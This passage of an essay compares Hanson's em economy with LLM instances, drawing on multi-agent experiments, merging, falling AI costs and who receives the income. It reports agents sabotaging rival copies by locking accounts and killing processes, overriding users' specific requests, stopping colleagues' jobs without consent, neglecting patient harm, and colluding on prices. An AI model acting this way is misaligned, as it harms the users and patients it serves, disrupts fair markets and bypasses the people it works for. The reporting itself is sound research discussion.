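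These results show that a group of copies can be peaceful, violent or helpless depending on the model. Violation rates varied with the model, not the role. A risk researcher agent broke the rules in 0.07% of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6% when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. The other agents in a town may matter too, since Grok agents had a lower violation rate in the mixed town. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of kinship, because a peaceful model may be peaceful with anyone. Akkil and colleagues reported only one representative run per town, though repeated runs had the same broad outcomes.

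Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested kinship more directly by telling models that they were playing against themselves. This had no consistent effect on how much they contributed. Two players each received ten points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, so contributing raised the pair's total but lowered the giver's own. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, all four models gave 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if told the other player was a copy. When the instructions were selfish, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often gave more if told this. With reworded instructions, most of the differences shrank to less than a point. The opponent was really a different model, so the experiment tested how models act when they believe they face a copy, not how copies play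 together.

Conflicting orders can turn copies against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, instances of every model tested began to sabotage each other by locking accounts and running scripts that killed rival processes. Each model had 120 runs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of theirs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. This resembles Johns working for rival firms, except that the instances had no clan reputation to protect and no clan to arbitrate.

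### When copies share a goal but divide the work

Copies can also fail each other without any conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Their task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

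To save money, the teams let more sepsis cases go undetected than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models. Srinivasan and colleagues traced most of it to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Team members tested the finished system less often, noticed harm less often and did less about the harm they noticed, and these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the same behaviours explained less.

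Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was an ordinary division of responsibility, in which one programmer had authority over the safety of the whole system and the manager wrote a safety document for everyone. The result supports Hanson's claim that shared values do not guarantee coordination. But the study had no teams of different models, so it does not show whether copies neglect shared problems more than strangers do.

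### When copies work for different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each acting for one user, with a single coordinator acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. Sonnet 5 teams achieved 12%, while a Sonnet 5 coordinator achieved 32%. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

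How much agents respected each other's work depended on the model. Opus 5 agents never stopped or cut back a colleague's job without consent, while GPT and Qwen agents did so about four to seven times per run. When agents instead placed group food orders and travel bookings, at least one agent overrode a user's specific request in 72% of Opus 5 runs.

Teams do worse than coordinators partly because their information is scattered. In a simulated clinic where agents had to book urgent patients into a full calendar, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded in 93% of cases and the coordinator in 97% when each patient gave all the facts in one call. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' rate fell to 57% and the coordinator's to 93%. Even a loyal clan would face this problem, because copies that have diverged do not know what the others have learned.

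Better procedures removed much of the gap. In the clinic, the success of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when they were instructed to insist on a same-day booking, act on facts from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. For the computing budget, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. These results support Hanson's view that ordinary institutions can achieve much of what shared loyalty would. But the procedures depend on someone with the authority to set rules for every agent, and copies working for rival employers may have no such person.

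### When similarity helps and when it hurts

Copies tend to make the same choice, which is harmful when they need to spread out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told 50 GPT agents that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch. Ems who had lived apart for years would probably vary more, but fresh copies of one em might make the same mistake.

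The same tendency makes it easy for copies to collude. Anthropic's researchers had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. An em firm that took bids from three suppliers could face the same problem if each supplier used a copy of John to set prices, even if the copies never spoke to each other.

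## Where do LLM instances depart from Hanson's ems?

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, imagines companies where AI systems descended from LLMs do every job, including the chief executive's. He argues that their collective advantages come from being digital and have nothing to do with "raw IQ", because a firm could copy such workers, merge what they learn, distil them into cheaper specialists and let whole organisations evolve. The essay, which Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, leaves out emulations. He says he is 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

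### What Patel adds to Hanson

Hanson had already made much of Patel's case. Patel says a firm could spread training costs over thousands of copies, so it could afford to give each one the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field. He also suggests copying whole teams that had worked well together, which Hanson proposed in 1994 under the name "team families". Both expect larger firms, Patel because the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms grow when organising work inside them becomes cheaper. Patel doubts that one company would take over the whole economy, because a firm's internal plans need an outside check, which profits and losses provide.

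In Patel's scenario, unlike Hanson's, a central model learns from its copies. The example is an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Its copies replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review code and answer customers. The central model then absorbs what they have learned and sends out updated copies. An em chief executive could put a spur in every meeting, but would have to read a report from each one to find out what it learned.

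Patel also thinks successful AI firms could reproduce by copying their culture along with their staff. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that excellent companies don't take over every market because they are made of people and cannot copy themselves.

Patel is too optimistic about how well the copies would cooperate. He expects their goals not to conflict with the firm's, but in experiments copies of one model have sabotaged each other's work and left shared problems for others to solve. He is more convincing about a conflict between AI managers and shareholders, since the managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

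### Why merging matters so much

In 1994 Hanson named three developments that would end the upload era: human-level AI at a competitive cost, substantial redesign of minds, and the merging of separate copies. He warned that many of his conclusions might then no longer apply. The Age of Em treats merging as one of several variations on its main scenario.

Merging a spur's memories back into the original would change the case for spurs, because the original would keep what the spur learned. In the earlier example of a three-hour task, using a spur saved $2.50 after the cost of reading its report. If merging cost $1, using the spur would still save money, however valuable the lesson was.

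Merging would also weaken Hanson's reply to Shulman that a superorganism could not combine what its short-lived copies learned from different tasks. A group that could merge its members would have specialists' skills and could correct differences in its members' values at the same time. But merging could spread one member's bad habit or deliberate sabotage to all of them.

Old age would also matter less. Hanson expects ems to grow inflexible with experience and become uncompetitive within a few subjective centuries, so their employers have to go back to a younger copy and train it. If the younger mind could absorb the older one's lessons, employers would not have to repeat that training.

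### How LLMs share what they learn

LLM instances normally use the same stored weights without changing them. If one instance finds a better way to search a database, a later instance won't have that method unless someone passes it on. The simplest way to do that is a written note, which takes up some of the context of each instance that reads it, though ems could leave notes too.

Developers can also collect records of work by many instances, pick out the successful attempts and train the next version on them. Every instance of that version then starts with the resulting improvement. Patel compares this to Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which learns from the driving records of millions of people.

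Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Developers mostly use it to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but a single student model can also learn from several specialised teachers. That comes close to merging a lawyer with an engineer, although the student learns only what is in the examples. Developers can also average the weights of two models trained from the same parent, which sometimes preserves the skills of both.

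Patel expects much more than this. He forecasts that copies will exchange their internal representations directly and that engineers will write particular insights into the weights, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He offers no evidence that this will work.

In 2025, LLMs were known to be weak at continual learning, which means improving from experience on the job. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists continual learning as a challenge for AI progress. Its first recommended reading on the subject is another essay by Patel, about why he didn't think human-level AI was right around the corner.

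Training a model on the pooled records of its copies is a slow form of merging. It happens in batches, and the developer chooses what to keep. It works better for jobs like programming, where tests make good attempts easy to find, than for jobs like business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether an attempt worked. Copies doing similar work will also have many of the same experiences, so a million hours of their records may contain far less than a million hours' worth of lessons.

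Confidentiality also limits merging. Patel imagines a firm merging its own workers, but rival firms often rent instances of the same model. A law firm that lets the developer train on its records may also be teaching its competitors' instances. Hanson's em auditor protects a client's secrets by ending after its report, but the transcript of an LLM session can survive after the session ends.

Even so, batch merging violates Hanson's assumption that what separate copies learn stays separate. His account of spurs and clans carries over least well to LLM instances, because both depend on copies diverging permanently.

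### When every copy gets redesigned

In Hanson's scenario, people can make only small tweaks to ems, so an em economy improves its workers mainly by selecting and training them, and then makes more copies. LLM developers replace the underlying model every few months, so the number of workers and their ability rise together.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost falls by a factor of about 169 over two years, while the cost of a machine worker in Hanson's growth model only halves. The price of real work may fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, but the gap between the two rates is very large.

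Prices that fall this fast leave little time to recover the cost of training. If a model's price followed the 13-fold trend while its sales stayed constant, its revenue would fall by about 19% each month. Over its whole life the model would earn only about five times its first month's revenue, half of it in the first three months or slightly longer. Growing sales can extend this period, but a trained em whose skills stayed useful for decades would be a much safer investment.

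An LLM's reputation would also become outdated sooner than an em's. John's record helps lenders because each new copy is still recognisably John. When a developer replaces a model, the old model's record is weaker evidence about the new one, so customers have to test it.

Copies of an LLM can cost less to run than the original. An em plumber needs a whole emulated human brain, including parts that plumbing doesn't use, such as those that enjoy music. Patel expects distilled copies to specialise heavily in skills, which take up a lot of space in a model, while sharing most factual knowledge, which takes up very little. A firm could then use a large model for a hard decision and a small one for routine work. Firms in the em economy can't choose between mind sizes this way, beyond whatever modest changes in brain size engineers manage.

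AI also speeds up the redesign of AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25, and seven months later by a factor of 4. Employees probably overestimate the effect, and coding is only part of research. The update also cites a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

Scott Alexander doubted that em minds would stay nearly fixed. In his 2016 review on Slate Star Codex, he worried that employers would control the reward centres of their ems' brains, so that an em might never want to think about anything except its task. He expected a competitive economy to produce minds that only roughly resembled human ones, and he predicted that AI would be "totally inhuman".

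LLMs support part of Alexander's argument, because developers change them a great deal without fully understanding them. Developers reward the behaviour they want over many examples and keep the version that performs best. Ems might be harder to change this way, since an emulation copies the brain's own method of learning, which no engineer designed. Alexander was less accurate about how alien AI would be, at least on the surface, because LLMs learn from human writing and can talk much as people do.

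### Who receives the income?

Hanson's wage argument depends on some capable ems accepting low pay. That condition is unnecessary for LLM instances, because companies own them and pay them no wage. An instance has no minimum standard of living, and nobody asks for its consent before copying it, so its owner can offer its work at running cost from the first day.

An em on a subsistence wage spends nearly all its pay on hardware, energy and services, and an LLM's running costs go to the same kinds of firm. The difference is in who gets any surplus above those costs. A skilled em clan could keep it and buy its members a little more leisure, while with LLMs it goes to the model's developer, the owner of the chips or the customer.

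Suppose, with invented figures, that an instance does work worth $50 an hour on chips that cost $2 an hour to supply and power. If several developers offer equally good models and chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price towards $2 and customers gain almost $48. If only one developer has a capable model, it can charge nearly $50 and keep most of the difference. If many developers have capable models but chips are scarce, they bid chip rents up towards $50, and the chip owners collect the gain.

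High rents would not last forever, because investors have a reason to build more chips when a chip that costs $2 an hour rents for $50. How long the high rents last depends on how fast factories and power plants can expand. Meanwhile, scarcity protects human workers, because an employer who has to pay almost $50 for an hour of AI work has little reason to replace a person who does the same work for $50. Human pay falls when chips become plentiful, as it does in Hanson's growth model when investors keep adding machine workers.

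Patel expects intellectual property to gain value as labour becomes easy to copy. General Motors could hire any number of Tesla's engineers, or copy workers just as good, and still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. He also thinks some roles would stay expensive even if copies were cheap. An AI chief executive could justify $100 billion a year in computing, he argues, since one better decision at a company as large as Google might be worth billions.

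Hanson's 1994 essay gives a different picture of ownership, in which having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as oneself, leaving hardly any point in working. That is true for people who own the AIs or shares in the firms that do, but anyone who lives on wages alone loses income and gains only cheaper goods. Hanson's advice to hold a broad mix of assets therefore applies at least as strongly with LLMs as with ems.

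### Which comes first?

The book assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrive. In Klein's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson describes the book as an analysis of the world if ems are "the first kind of cheap human level AI".

Hanson reached this view partly by asking experienced AI researchers about progress in their own fields. They typically told him they had seen 5 to 10% of the necessary progress in 20 years, which at a constant rate implies 200 to 400 years in total. Alexander objected that Hanson set aside surveys of hundreds of researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and applied no similar test to his own guess that ems were about a century away. He added that inventors usually succeed without copying biology. The Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't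 flap its wings, and in 2016 researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm with only a few neurons.

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when the early language model GPT-3 was still in the news, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it would not arrive within 30 years, and offered to bet on it. He thought emulations were a bit more likely than LLM-based systems to reach that level first. He had left graduate school in the 1980s because impressive AI demonstrations convinced him that success was near, and he had seen similar demonstrations in every decade since. He preferred to track the share of world income paid for AI, which was then tiny and rising slowly.

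AI abilities in late 2026 make the "less than halfway" assumption very hard to defend for work done on a computer. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of that staff's work. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

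These results count heavily against Hanson's forecast of which technology comes first, but they do not settle whether the book would describe an em economy correctly. He never claimed certainty about either. Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* cites odds of less than one in a thousand that the book's forecast is completely accurate. Hanson has quoted the book as giving at least a 5% chance that it will be a useful guide, even without assuming its premises, while Alexander's review reports that estimate as 10%. Hanson later raised his estimate to 80% and offered to bet at even odds.

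Hanson offered to bet on what would happen after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. He claimed that within some number of economic doublings, there would be a period when more than some percentage of world income goes to em work, and that his book would be a useful guide to the world of that period. He left both numbers open, though he said the book would still be fairly relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income. His wording doesn't require ems to arrive before AI, and the bet would never be decided if ems never became that cheap.

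Hanson could still lose if ems arrived and AI did every job for less, because ems would then earn almost nothing. His case for 80% was that AI would improve gradually, through many specialised tools, and leave ems plenty of tasks that human brains do better. He also argued that ems would run on modern hardware, so AI would lose the hardware advantage it has over biological brains. The hardware argument still holds, but LLMs weaken the rest of the case, because one general model can now do expert work in many fields. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) describes AI going from "dumber than a child" to expert level in many domains within a few years. Ems would have to compete on cost with software that keeps getting cheaper, while each em would still require running an entire brain.

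Physical work may be the best remaining opening for ems. Aaronson remarks that he still unloads his own dishwasher, and in 1994 Hanson argued that human brains are especially good at dealing with the physical world. But ems don't exist yet, and they would need robot bodies to do this work. An estimate of 80% depends on this opening, or a similar one, lasting until ems arrive. Given recent progress in AI, that estimate looks much too high.

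Hanson was still speaking on the subject in 2026, when he gave a talk under the book's title at an event of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit. In his blog post *AI is Acceleration*, online by April 2026, he writes that recent events have taught little new about AI's social impact. He thinks most of what people fear from AI would eventually come without it, and AI may only bring it sooner. He now applies his wage argument to AIs and ems alike. When AIs can replace almost all human labour, he expects human wages to fall to what an AI needs to subsist, well below what a person needs. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs.
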